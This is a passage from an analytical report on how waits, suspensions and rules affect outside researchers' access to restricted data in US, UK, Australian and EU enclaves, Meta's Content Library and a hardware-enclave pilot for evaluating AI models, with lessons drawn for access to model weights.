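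The tax division asked in May to postpone its annual application window. Outside researchers who use its records become unpaid IRS employees for up to two years at a time, and a freeze on personnel work prevented the division from drawing up their agreements. Projects it had approved in the 2024 round could not begin and were still on hold in January 2026. These teams had already passed review, so figures for review time do not include their delay. Researchers could still request some tax data through the research data centres. IRS's *2025 Joint Statistical Research Program application window postponed* states that the decision did not affect those requests.

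Johnson argued in *Losing The SOI Joint Statistical Research Program Would Harm Tax Administration* that the suspension would mean fewer independent analyses of the tax system just as major changes to tax law and a historic fall in IRS staffing took effect. Outside research would be most useful in such a period, but the host is also least able to support it then.

BLS restricted access the most. Its *Notice of Suspension of some Restricted Data Access* (2025), dated 9 June, closed every programme to new applicants except the National Longitudinal Surveys of Youth, which follow groups of young people through their lives. It also suspended the access of researchers already working on other data. NCSES, which dates the suspension to July, reports that BLS cancelled pending and ongoing projects on the suspended datasets. BLS made an exception only for ongoing projects on a file of fatal workplace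 injuries, which it let continue until June 2026.

The Center for Behavioral Health Statistics and Quality, which holds data from the national survey of drug use, paused new applications in June and planned to start accepting them again in mid-January 2026. It cleared its backlog and continued to review output. Continued output review matters to researchers with projects under way, because they can't take even finished work out of the enclave without it.

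All four agencies said they paused because they lacked staff or resources, and none cited a breach of confidentiality or misconduct by researchers. The time limits did not prevent the pauses. The White House budget office, which set the limits, is supposed to work with an agency that falls out of compliance, but in practice it issued guidance that agencies should pause by putting a notice on the portal, emailing the affected researchers and sending regular updates.

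### What had reopened by late 2026

BLS began accepting applications for the fatal-injuries file again on 1 April 2026. It kept applications suspended for every other dataset outside the youth surveys (*Reopening of CFOI Research File Applications*, 2026). BLS has also ended its agreement with the research data centres, so researchers now use its virtual enclave to reach the data it still offers. They connect from an approved place at their own institution, and for the most sensitive files that place must be a locked room.

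The tax division reopened to applications in September 2026, more than two years after its previous window in June 2024. Under IRS's *2026 Joint Statistical Research Program Call for Proposals* (2026), it will announce its selections on 4 January 2027 and begin onboarding on 1 February. The call gives no dates for the approved projects that the division had put on hold. One title on the division's list of refusals, about people who delay filing their tax returns, also appears among the applications now under review, so at least one team seems to have waited to reapply.

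Meanwhile NCSES replaced the application website, opening the new portal on 15 June 2026 after a freeze of almost three weeks. During the freeze, according to NCSES's *SAP Portal Transition*, researchers could not start or edit applications and agencies could not decide them. NCSES promised that the new site would be easier to use, perform better and have built-in support. Garnier notes that the data catalogue, the participating agencies and the application itself stayed the same. Each agency's page shows the number and stage of the applications it has received, which helps researchers see whether the agency is making decisions. A better website may save researchers hours of form-filling, but it does not shorten background checks or give agencies more staff.

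### A long wait and an unpredictable one

Researchers can plan around a long wait if they know how long it will be. They can apply early, teach or finish another paper in the meantime, and ask a funder for a later start date. An unpredictable wait may do more damage even if it is no longer on average. If one host always takes nine months, and another takes five months in 80% of cases and 25 months in the rest, both average nine months. A doctoral student with 18 months of funding left can safely use the first host, but has a one-in-five chance of running out of money while waiting for the second.

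Cancellation is a further risk because it can come after the researcher has done most of the work. A BLS user whose project ended in 2025 had already written the proposal, obtained the legal agreement and learned the data. Researchers deciding whether to start such a project have to consider the chance of losing that work, which a published average review time doesn't help them estimate. A cautious researcher might avoid a host with a short average review time but an uncertain budget. Researchers in a weight access scheme would face the same risk if the host cut the staff who ran it, since they would have no copy of the weights to continue with. They would also have to weigh the wait for access against the time open-weight models take to catch up.

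SSRS's *EMERGE Public Data User Survey Report* (2026) found that disruptions to federal data had led many users to delay, scale back or cancel projects, while others turned to older data or alternative sources. The survey covered all kinds of federal data, so it can't isolate the effect of waiting for access to an enclave.

No known study has measured how many researchers the wait has deterred, and the application metrics don't show this. The reopened tax programme provides only weak evidence. Its page showed 65 applications under review in autumn 2026, compared with an average of about 88 in the two earlier windows, even though some demand should have built up during the two years when researchers could not apply. The suspension may have deterred some of them, but the page still described the window as open, so the final number may be higher. The move from June to September, or the topics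 the IRS favoured in its new call, could also have affected the number of applications.

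## Remote access in Europe and Australia: use once travel is removed

A research data centre on campus shortens the journey to the data, and remote access can remove it. If travel was the main obstacle, use should rise sharply once researchers can work at their own desks, but if the obstacle was approval, use should hardly change.

Nagaraj and Tranchero note that some countries, especially in Northern Europe, let researchers connect through an encrypted virtual private network (VPN) or give them devices that check their identity biometrically. The UK and the United States started with secure rooms and extended access to researchers' homes around the time of the Covid-19 pandemic, so they allow something closer to a before-and-after comparison. Australia instead reformed its approval process, through a law meant to make government data easier to obtain.

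### The UK service since 2020

The UK Office for National Statistics (ONS) opened its service for outside researchers in January 2004. According to the UK Data Service's *Celebrating 21 years of the Secure Research Service (SRS)*, researchers at first had to book a session and travel to a secure room, where a team of four managed standalone computers. The service, now called the Secure Research Service, has become the country's largest "trusted research environment", the usual British term for a secure data enclave. In March 2020 ONS began letting some researchers connect from home.

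Sixteen months later, South (2021), in *ONS Secure Research Service (SRS) update*, gave figures for the service's size. The table adds later figures from ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025), an earlier ADR UK report, and ONS's quarterly count. ADR UK (Administrative Data Research UK) helps fund the service.

| Date | Accredited researchers | Live projects | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
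| July 2021 | Over 4,000 | Over 600 | About 115 |
| 2023–24 | – | About 800 | – |
| 2025 | Over 6,000 | About 800 | 142 |
| July 2026 | – | 868 | – |

The number of live projects grew by up to 45 per cent in five years, with most of the increase coming before 2024. But home access had already begun by the first date in the table, so these figures can't show whether use jumped when researchers no longer had to travel. Use had probably begun growing earlier, because South described several years of growth and ONS had been adding servers since July 2018 to meet demand.

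More data could explain much of the later increase. In July 2021 the service had about 5.2 live projects per dataset. At that rate, the 142 datasets available in 2025 would have supported about 740 projects, an increase of about 140, compared with the roughly 200 actually added. This is a rough check, because one project may use several datasets and some datasets are far more popular than others. But ADR UK's funding had brought in records from the education and justice ministries, which would have given researchers who wanted them a reason to join even if they still had to travel.

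ONS made several other changes when it introduced home access. It opened the service 24 hours a day, added data about the pandemic, and replaced its classroom training with a shorter online course. By July 2021 it was training about 100 new researchers a month. ADR UK reported that in a later year ONS both expanded remote access and approved projects faster. So even if use clearly jumped, we could not separate the effect of removing travel from the effects of easier training and faster approval.

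The number of accredited researchers is a poor measure of uptake. According to ADR UK, about 1,900 of the 6,000 were working on live projects at any one time in 2025. ONS's *The future of the Secure Research Service*, a message to users, puts the number at around 1,500. On either figure, most accredited researchers were not using the data. Some had presumably finished their projects, and others may have been waiting for approval of a new one. Accreditation requires training and an assessment, so it is a smaller commitment than a project. It doesn't seem to limit the number of projects, though it may deter some people from starting the training.

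The number of new projects is a better guide. ONS recorded 254 in the year to July 2026. With 868 projects live, the average project lasts about 3.4 years if numbers are roughly steady, so the live count changes slowly. The most useful comparison would be with the number of projects that began in 2018 or 2019, before anyone could work from home. About half of the roughly 200 projects that closed in 2023–24 had already produced publications, although ADR UK's count includes blog posts and news items.

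### Conditions for working from home

Home access did not change the approval process. In South's account, the researcher is first trained and assessed. ONS or another accredited host then checks that the project is feasible, the data owner agrees in principle, and the project's ethics are assessed. The proposal then goes to a national accreditation panel, and sometimes to an ethics committee as well. Finally, ONS staff bring the data into the secure environment and check every result before it leaves. They cleared 2,000 outputs in 2020, roughly three for each live project, and will have more to check if home access attracts more projects.

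In 2020 researchers needed further approval to work from home. ONS considered whether a project mattered to the pandemic response or the running of public services, whether delay would do significant harm, whether a government body had commissioned it, and whether its deadline or funding was at risk. The data owner also had to agree. The first projects approved for home working were therefore likely to be urgent and well connected, and might have produced more than others even from a secure room.

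The researcher's employer had to accept liability for any misuse, and the researcher had to be in the UK and connect from a work computer through the employer's VPN. ONS still requires an agreement with the employer, called Assured Organisational Connectivity, which has one level for office access and another for home access. Researchers whose employers have no agreement still have to book and travel to a secure room or a SafePod, a small secure booth. A large university can meet the security standards once for hundreds of staff, whereas a small charity may decide that one project doesn't justify the effort.

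ONS told users that a small number of researchers had broken these conditions, whether by accident or on purpose, by connecting over their home wifi instead of through their organisation's network. A host that allows home access can't supervise the room as it would a research data centre, so it has to rely on the employer and on the researcher following instructions.

### Remote access to the US centres

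The US Census Bureau started its remote access pilot in 2019 with a small group of researchers, and excluded anyone working with records from the IRS. This was a large exclusion for economists, because the Bureau's business data draw heavily on tax records. The Bureau expanded the pilot during the pandemic. Nagaraj and Tranchero's estimates, including their finding that a centre's effect falls by more than half at 50 miles, don't cover these changes, because projects using remote access would publish only after the study's sample ended in 2019.

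The U.S. Census Bureau's *Secure Remote Access for FSRDC Research*, last revised in April 2025, opens most of the Bureau's own data to home use, including most of the data mixed with federal tax information. The Bureau of Economic Analysis and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics also allow it. Six other bodies did not:

- the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality
- the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which has since ended its agreement with the centres
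- the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission
- the National Center for Health Statistics
- the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration
- the Federal Reserve Board's unit for microeconomic surveys

A project qualifies for remote access only if all its datasets do. An economist who studies employers' health insurance with Census data may be able to work at home, but would have to return to the centre for the whole project after adding a restricted file from the National Center for Health Statistics. Remote access therefore helps least with projects that combine sources, although combining them is one of the main attractions of a shared network.

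The rules also do little for newcomers. The Bureau states that there is "no direct-to-remote option", so researchers new to the network must begin their first project in one of its physical centres. They must first pass the background check, and they need either an affiliation with a partner institution or the money to pay for a seat. Someone who lives 200 miles from a centre still has to find the time and money to work there before they can work from home, although this initial period is much easier than travelling back and forth for years and might remove the need to hire an assistant.

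Researchers who work from home must set aside a single approved workspace and let an administrator inspect it by video at least once a year. The U.S. Census Bureau's *FSRDC Researcher Experience and Resources* bars phones, tablets and any other computer from the room. Researchers who move house lose remote access until the Bureau approves the new workspace. A professor with a spare room can probably comply easily, but a doctoral student in a shared flat may not be able to. Once approved, team members in different cities can work together in the same secure computing environment.

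The difference between agencies makes it possible to test whether more researchers apply when they can work at home under these rules. A researcher could compare, before and after the change, the number of new projects using data that became available at home with the number using data that did not, much as Nagaraj and Tranchero compared universities with and without a new centre. The comparison would have to allow for the common application introduced in December 2022 and for the suspensions of 2025, which affected some agencies much more than others.

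### Australia's scheme for sharing government data

Australia's Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022 was aimed more at whether agencies share data than at where researchers use it. It allows federal agencies to share data for government services, policy or research even when other laws would prohibit it, although they must still comply with the Privacy Act. Government bodies and universities first obtain accreditation, then request data from the agency that holds it (the data custodian). An accredited body can also become a data service provider and host data for others.

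The scheme could also have removed travel for some academics. The Office of the National Data Commissioner's *Data Availability and Transparency Act* (2025) lists the University of Melbourne as a provider of secure access through its own data laboratory. A researcher there could, in principle, analyse federal records without leaving the university.

The scheme had given universities no data by late 2025. The Department of Finance's *Statutory Review of the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022* (2025), led by the economist Stephen King, found eight registered agreements, all between federal government bodies and all to build the National Disability Data Asset. Custodians had agreed to no other requests under the Act. King concluded that the Act had not achieved its objectives.

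The table draws on figures from the Commissioner's office and the review, and on two later sources. The Department of Finance's *Data Availability and Transparency (DAT) Act* (2026) is a briefing for a parliamentary hearing. Mondaq's *The future of the Data Availability and Transparency Act* gives the number of universities in March 2026. "General requests" were made through the scheme's website but relied on other legal powers.

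| | April 2025 | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited universities | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| All accredited bodies | 35 | 40 | 41 |
| Requests under the scheme | 31 | 37 | 39 |
| General requests | 23 | 25 | 25 |
| Instances of data sharing, all requests | 25 | – | 27 |

The scheme received fewer than ten requests a year over its first four years, and only two in the six months to March 2026, although the National Data Commissioner's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) describes a "steady flow". The count of 25 instances of sharing also overstates the scheme's activity, because fourteen took place outside it. Of the other eleven, eight were the disability agreements and three came from variations to existing agreements.

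Agencies share far more data by other means. In an informal survey, they reported more than 11,000 agreements outside the Act, some of which may predate it. The scheme's 39 requests therefore can't fairly be compared with the 254 projects that began in the UK service in a year, because ONS counts everything in an established enclave, while the Australian scheme is one legal route among many. Australian researchers rarely obtained government data through the scheme, which was designed to make access easier, but they may have obtained it by other routes.

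### Eight universities and two years

In its submission to the review, Universities Australia, which represents the country's universities, complained that only eight of them had accreditation and that data requests could take up to two years. The number was correct at the time, as the official list for 30 April 2025 contains eight universities. The last of these, the University of Tasmania, gained accreditation that day, and four more had joined by the end of September.

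Universities could apply for accreditation from August 2022, but the first to receive it, the University of New South Wales, had to wait until November 2023. Accreditation has been quicker since then. The Commissioner's office aims to decide within two months for data users and three for service providers, and has consistently met both targets since October 2023. Slow processing therefore can't fully explain why so few universities had joined by 2025. Many may have seen little reason to apply, since accredited universities still had no data from the scheme.

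The two-year figure is much harder to confirm. Universities Australia gave no cases or data to support it. The Department of Finance review quoted the claim alongside an official average of 39 days to assess a request, as of May 2025, without reconciling the two. Two agencies averaged 79 and 111 days. Taken alone, the overall average compares well with the 53 days that single-agency reviews averaged in the United States in 2025.

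Both figures could be accurate, because they measure different things. Universities Australia was describing the longest waits, possibly including requests made outside the scheme, whereas the official figure is an average for a few dozen requests within it. The average covers only the assessment of a request, so it excludes the time a university spends obtaining accreditation. Quick refusals also lower it.

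A researcher can wait much longer than the average suggests. On a few requests, Monash University researchers waited three months under the scheme before the agency told them to start again through its own process, which added another three months. The six-month total is still far short of two years, and without records of individual cases, the two-year claim is best treated as an unconfirmed report of the worst delays.

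### Why accreditation did not lead to data

Accreditation shows that an organisation can handle data safely, but does not entitle it to any. The Act allows custodians to refuse a request for any reason. They must explain a refusal in writing within 28 days, but the explanation need not be informative, and the applicant can't have the decision reviewed. The Act sets no fixed deadline for the decision itself.

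Refusal becomes more likely when several agencies hold parts of the data, because each has a veto. Suppose three agencies must agree and each would independently approve 80 per cent of requests. The chance that all three approve is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. Real agencies' decisions are probably related, so the true figure could be higher, but each additional veto can only lower it.

King blamed the incentives as well as the law. The benefits of sharing go to the researcher and the public, while the custodian does the work and takes the blame if something goes wrong. He thought agencies had become more cautious since large data breaches and an inquiry into Robodebt, a discredited government scheme for recovering welfare payments. The Act also imposes just under 70 requirements on data-sharing agreements, although some apply only to certain projects. Many agencies already had simpler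 ways to share data and kept using them. Even those building the disability resource told the review they would stop using the Act for it.

Some custodians also repeated checks that accreditation was supposed to settle. Monash reported that agencies had refused to let researchers use its accredited environment and had sent them to a different one. Other agencies carried out separate security assessments. An AI company could create the same problem if it accredited outside researchers but let the team responsible for each model refuse them without giving meaningful reasons. The company could then report a growing number of accredited researchers while very few of them worked on its models.

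Other researchers could not seek accreditation because only government bodies and universities are eligible under the Act. The Murdoch Children's Research Institute runs GenV, a long-term study of children's health in the state of Victoria. Nearly 125,000 people have consented to GenV linking their data, including explicit consent for their Medicare records. But because the institute is an independent medical research institute, it has to apply to each data custodian separately, often spending about six months on each application. It also has to keep the data in several secure environments. Remote access to each environment would save travel, but GenV's researchers still couldn't analyse all the records together.

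King makes a strong case for reforming the law's design, but it is less certain how much use would follow. Most of his evidence about users comes from submissions and meetings, in which universities and research institutes had an interest in easier access and custodians in keeping control. Both groups still broadly supported accreditation, and some said preparing for it had improved how they managed data. Few thought the Act worked well as it stood.

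The review recommended simpler legislation, a presumption that custodians will share data, and the admission of non-profit research institutes. Custodians could refuse only in limited circumstances, and their refusals would be open to review. King advised the government to let the Act lapse if it did not adopt the central changes. The government published the review in March 2026, and two months later the Department of Finance briefing described a response as under development. In June the Office of the National Data Commissioner's *Statutory review of the DAT Act* still said that the government was considering one. The Act will expire on 1 April 2027 unless Parliament extends it, so a university that applies for accreditation now can't be sure that the scheme will last long enough for it to receive any data.

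## Meta's data enclave: access controlled by a company

The Australian agencies that held back data were public bodies, open to a government review, but a company that owns what researchers want to study usually has no duty to share it. AI companies are in this position with model weights. The nearest precedent is social media, where researchers need a company's records to study its effects on elections, teenagers and public debate. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, notes in its *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) that access to the platforms' internal data used to depend on voluntary initiatives, which limited what researchers could study.

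### Inside the Meta Content Library

The Meta Content Library is an archive of public posts from Facebook, Instagram, Threads and WhatsApp channels. Researchers can search it through a website, or query it from R or Python through a programming interface (API) and analyse the results inside a virtual enclave. According to Meta (2026), the library includes posts from personal accounts with as few as 100 followers, and a single query can return up to 100,000 results. Applicants must belong to a university or to a non-profit organisation for which research is a main purpose or core activity, which excludes commercial newsrooms and people who work alone.

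At first the University of Michigan's data archive, ICPSR, reviewed the applications. In December 2025 Meta handed the task to CASD, a French organisation that runs a secure data enclave for confidential records, and moved the application form to a portal that Meta hosts (Meta, 2025). According to Meta's *Get access*, CASD's review takes two to three weeks and Meta's own processing takes another two to three. CASD considers collaborators only after it has approved the lead researcher, so the whole team is ready after 8 to 12 weeks if the collaborators' applications take as long as the lead's. These figures are based on Meta's estimates, not measured averages, but they are short compared with the US research data centres, where vetting alone takes three to four months.

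Researchers who want the API must then choose between two enclaves, one belonging to the Social Media Archive (SOMAR), part of ICPSR, and the other to Meta. The table combines Meta's *Secure computing platforms* with the fees SOMAR has charged since March 2026.

| | SOMAR's enclave | Meta's enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $1,000 to start, then $371 a month | None |
| Languages | R, Python, Stata | R, Python, Stata |
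| Machine learning models | On request, after a security review | Approved models from the Hugging Face repository |
| Bringing in code | Staff review the files | Researchers paste it in |
| Taking out results | Staff review charts, tables and statistics | Automated export of code and charts, but not tables or summary statistics |
| Deletion | Researchers remove posts that have left the library every 180 days | Meta clears outputs and local files every month |

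Both enclaves exempt projects on systemic risks in the European Union from the deletion rules. Neither lets researchers export raw data. Meta expected to add a process for reviewing other outputs from its own enclave in early 2026. Without one, a researcher there could export a chart of regression estimates but not the table behind it. SOMAR requires researchers to request an export at least ten business days before a deadline, according to its *FAQ*, while the US Census Bureau advises six weeks.

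Computing at SOMAR used to be free, but a new project there now costs $5,452 in its first year. That is well below the $15,000 to $20,000 that non-members usually pay at a US research data centre, but it is a lot for a social scientist without a grant. The free alternative is the enclave run by Meta, the company the researcher is studying.

### What researchers made of it

Published evidence about researchers' experience is limited. In *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), an interview study, one US researcher said he had not "really used" the library because it restricts how much data he can get at a time. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports a limit of 1,000 queries in any seven days. A project needing one query for each of 5,000 local politicians would take at least four weeks to cover them once. The paper also reports that platforms often require advance approval of analysis code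 and restrict software libraries by default. In Meta's two enclaves, though, researchers can install standard R and Python packages themselves.

Meta lets users download posts only from widely followed accounts, which for Facebook pages means at least 15,000 followers or likes. Researchers in Europe interviewed for *Post-Post-API Age* objected that this makes smaller countries harder to study, and one thought Meta had set its thresholds with the United States in mind. A mayor with 8,000 followers may be an important politician in Slovenia, but researchers can only read the mayor's posts in the library, not download them.

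These interviews show what annoyed some researchers, but not how many gave up. There is no known public count of the library's applications, active projects or resulting papers. Meta asks researchers to notify it when they publish, so it may be able to list the papers. A count of approved researchers would be less useful because, as in the UK service, many may not be active users.

The library replaced CrowdTangle, which let approved users, including journalists, follow public posts and download them to their own computers. Meta closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) dates the library's launch to 2023, so some researchers could have used either tool for at least seven months. The number who chose the library while the easier tool was still open would be direct evidence of how much the enclave's restrictions deter people, but nobody appears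 to have published it.

A study could follow the people who had published with CrowdTangle and record whether they moved to the library, found another source or changed subject. This would be more reliable than comparing papers from the two tools, because papers based on CrowdTangle data will keep appearing for years after the closure. Researchers had already downloaded the data, and journals are slow. Some researchers may prefer the library's data. Bellingcat's *Meta Content Library*, a guide for investigators, describes the library as the only source sanctioned by Meta that shows how many times a post has been viewed.

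### Europe's legal right to data

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two rights to access data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Article 40(12), in effect since 2023, covers data that anyone can see on the platform, while Article 40(4), fully in effect since October 2025, covers data that the public can't see (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*).

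Under Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act, the company decides who qualifies for access. Meta designed the Content Library partly to meet data-access requirements of this kind. The arrangement has worked badly at X, formerly Twitter. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data Under the* Digital Services Act (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that the European Commission found X accepted only 4.7 per cent of requests. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. The German news site Netzpolitik reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission counted anything over two months as undue delay. The Commission also ruled that X could not make access depend on payment or on belonging to an institution. The decision concerned only X, but Meta's library also requires an affiliation.

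Researchers have also gone to court. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit group, free access until the end of June for work on the Hungarian elections. The group had lost an earlier case because the court thought it had waited too long to sue. In July the Commission accepted X's promises of a free API and faster vetting. Samuel (2026) points out in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers Only If They Last* that a tracker of researchers' applications had not recorded any case of X granting direct access. The tracker includes only cases that researchers choose to report, but the Commission's own figure is almost as low.

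Article 40(4) takes the decision away from the company and gives it to national regulators, called Digital Services Coordinators. The process has five steps:

1. The researcher writes a separate application for each platform. It must show that the team is independent of commercial interests, can protect the data, and needs them to study a "systemic risk" such as illegal content or harm to elections.
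2. The researcher submits the application either to the regulator at home or to the one in the country where the platform is established. For most large platforms that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
3. The regulator at home, if the researcher chose that route, gives a non-binding opinion. The regulator where the platform is established decides, within about 80 working days.
4. If it approves, it sends the company a formal request for the data. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger its security or its trade secrets.
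5. The regulator has another 15 days to rule on the changes. It can also end access later if the researchers no longer meet the conditions, as a law firm's guide on Mondaq notes.

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes the experience of one of the first teams to apply. Two computer scientists and a legal scholar at Dutch universities wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two of the three had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and received a rejection on 19 February 2026. The regulator found they had failed five of the seven criteria. Their data security plans followed the standards that had won them research grants, but did not satisfy the regulator. They also failed to prove that they worked at a university, because their documents were not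 in English or Irish. They had applied through the Dutch regulator, the route that Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* recommends to researchers in the EU.

Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that an application is really a legal case brought by a university. They advise researchers to involve the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start, and to apply only when fully prepared. The advice is sensible, but it favours universities that can spare such staff and will probably reduce the number of applications.

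The regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), a rate of about 88 a year for some 25 platforms and search engines. Researchers submitted about 437 a year through the common application for US statistical data before the suspensions of 2025. The European figure does not establish that demand is low, because the route was new and nobody could cite a successful application.

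*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026) reports that Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, said in a keynote on 16 September that regulators had still approved none of the requests. Eighty working days from 19 May ended in early September, so all 49 applications should have had a decision by then unless the count was paused. It may have been, because the regulators go through several rounds of questions with researchers before they consider approval. The total number of rejections is not public, so it is unclear how many teams the regulators have refused and how many are still waiting.

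The same law now applies to an AI company, OpenAI. The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so researchers can ask for OpenAI's internal data on systemic risks in the EU. No regulator is known to have decided whether that data could include a model's weights or activations, and OpenAI would probably object that they are trade secrets.

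### The estimate of 90 to 95 per cent

Burnat and Davidson are more hopeful about enclaves than this record suggests. They estimate that enclaves could recover 90 to 95 per cent of the research that was possible before platforms restricted access. They call this an unvalidated scenario estimate, and it rests on their own judgement of which types of research question an enclave could accommodate.

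The estimate is hard to reconcile with other parts of their paper. They acknowledge that an enclave holding one platform's data can't support research on how content moves between platforms, so the estimate can be right only if such research made up no more than a tenth of the total. They also estimate that federated learning, in which each company trains a shared model on its own data, would cover 15 to 20 per cent of research that the other methods miss. But if enclaves cover at least 90 per cent, at most 10 per cent remains. The percentages may refer to different totals, but the paper does not explain how.

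Burnat and Davidson's main precedent is the network of US research data centres, which they describe as a proven model with consistently high satisfaction among researchers. But only researchers who got in can report satisfaction. The network also provides no evidence of how much research survives when a host closes off data that used to be open, because the Census Bureau's confidential records were never open. And Burnat and Davidson propose hardware enclaves, not institutions like the research data centres.

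The larger problem is that the estimate covers what researchers could do, which may be far more than they would do. Suppose an enclave could accommodate 92 per cent of earlier studies, 60 per cent of the people who carried them out are eligible, and half of those think the application is worth the trouble. The enclave would then restore about 28 per cent of the studies (0.92 × 0.6 × 0.5). I invented the figures for eligibility and willingness to apply because no one has measured them, but leaving them out, as the estimate does, amounts to setting both at 100 per cent.

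Papers that used CrowdTangle could help test whether 90 to 95 per cent is feasible. A research team could draw a random sample of them and ask independent coders which ones the Content Library's rules would allow, including the query limit and the bar on raw exports. The team would then need to repeat some of those studies inside the enclave and record how long they took and where they failed, since rules that look harmless on paper can make a method impractical. To show how much research actually came back, it would also have to find out how many of the original researchers had applied to the library.

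### When the host has a stake in the results

Meta has a good deal to lose if a study finds that Instagram harms teenagers, whereas a statistical agency seldom cares whether a study finds that mergers raise prices. Meta's formal safeguards are better than one might expect. An outside body reviews applications, Meta does not ask to see manuscripts before publication, and it promised in a presentation not to restrict research topics. But Meta chose the reviewer, and it still decides what goes into the library and how much of it researchers can query.

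Meta's choice of which data to share matters most. Documents leaked in 2021 showed that Facebook's own researchers had found that Instagram made body image concerns worse for one in three of the teenage girls who already had them. Burnat and Davidson note that outsiders had no data that would let them detect how Instagram's algorithm promoted content harmful to body image, and that no platform's research programme provides such data. A researcher who followed every rule of the Content Library and could publish freely would still be unable to study how the algorithm promotes this content.

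A company might also favour projects that suit its interests. Burnat and Davidson observe that the projects TikTok approved mostly concerned users' behaviour or the platform's benefits, and they suspect that TikTok selected for such topics. They may be right, but applicants may also have proposed safe topics because they expected TikTok to refuse others. Researchers would need to see the rejected applications to find out.

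Researchers also have to trust that the data are complete. One interviewee in *Post-Post-API Age* compared a politician's posts in TikTok's research API with those in the app and found inaccuracies. He could check because the posts were public. A researcher in a weight access scheme could compare the model's answers with those ordinary customers receive, but would find it harder to confirm that the weights were the same. Attestation by a hardware enclave might help.

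The companies also have serious reasons for caution. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a political consultancy obtained data that an academic had collected from millions of Facebook profiles through an app. Burnat and Davidson accept that misuse and liability for breaches are legitimate concerns. Even public posts raise privacy questions, because people delete posts they regret, and Meta's deletion rules help protect those people. Goanta and Iamnitchi, whose application failed, would still be disappointed if researchers could get such sensitive data without strict safeguards.

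The best argument against the companies is that they sell data that they refuse to give researchers. Marsh and Seiling point out that anyone who paid $5,000 a month could get the data X withheld, so privacy can't have been X's only reason for withholding them. Burnat and Davidson go further and treat commercial sales as evidence that platforms' privacy arguments are largely a pretext. Their argument is persuasive for public posts, but much less so for records that no customer can buy, such as user reports or decisions to remove a post.

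This argument is less persuasive for most closed AI models, because a company that sells only black-box access isn't offering its customers the weights that it refuses to researchers. Its security concern is also stronger than Meta's, since it can't recall a stolen copy of the weights, whereas most of the posts in the Content Library are already visible online. Yet its conflict of interest is at least as serious, because researchers might find that its main product is unsafe. Outsiders would therefore struggle to tell a justified refusal from a self-interested one. Giving the decision to a regulator, as Article 40(4) does, avoids the conflict at that stage. But the regulator needs enough staff and technical knowledge to judge the applications, and the company still has to supply the data.

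## Trials of hardware enclaves for testing AI models

An outsider who tests a company's model has to trust the company to supply the right one, and the company has to trust the outsider not to copy it. The outsider may also need to keep the test questions secret, because a company that saw them could train its model on them. Hardware enclaves, which hide code and data from whoever operates the machine, could reduce all three risks, and several groups have tried them on AI models.

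These were feasibility tests among partners who had agreed to take part. Other researchers could not apply, so the trials do not measure uptake. They show what kinds of work the technology can support, and how much of the effort goes into getting two organisations to agree.

### The OpenMined pilot

OpenMined is a non-profit organisation that develops PySyft, an open-source Python framework for running code on material that the code's author can't see. In 2024 it ran a pilot with staff of the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, says the aim was to find out whether two organisations could agree on a computation and run it when each had information to keep secret.

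The pilot used only public materials. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that anyone can download, as a stand-in for its own models. AISI supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public dataset of biology questions and answers, in place of a confidential test.

Each party set up a small cluster of machines running a Datasite, the PySyft server that stores an organisation's assets and controls access to them. It uploaded its asset along with a mock version, which had the same format but invented contents. The hardware enclave ran separately on Microsoft's cloud, using an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics processor (GPU) to support this kind of protection. The parties then had to change their firewall rules and approve the connections between the three systems. After that, the evaluation took four steps:

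1. The researcher examined the mock model and mock dataset to learn their format.
2. The researcher wrote the evaluation in Python, tried it on the mocks and submitted it, with rules on what the program could take in and release.
3. Anthropic and AISI each reviewed the code and the rules. They could also check the enclave's attestation of which software it was running. Both then signed their approval.
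4. The enclave received the model and the questions over encrypted channels, ran the program, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

The program gave GPT-2 the biology questions and collected its answers. AISI could not see the weights, and Anthropic could not see the questions. But Anthropic could read the evaluation code (Beers and Toner, 2025, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*). The researcher could see the model's entire architecture, which a company would probably want to hide for its own model. Trask and colleagues left that problem to future work. They also warned that when a large model runs on many GPUs, the timing of messages between the GPUs could leak information about the model.

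With everyone on the same call, writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the program and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of this. People spent the rest, about 96 per cent of the time, preparing and agreeing on the computation. Beers and Toner say the run took "under two hours", a less precise figure that may cover more of the process.

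The 28 minutes exclude cluster setup and the time each organisation needed to authorise its staff to take part, so they are not comparable with a statistical agency's review time. Trask and colleagues name authorisation time as a measure of the method's bureaucratic burden but give no figure for it. It is the closest equivalent to the months that researchers spend waiting for access to a research data centre, and it would probably be much longer for a company risking its best model than for one lending out GPT-2.

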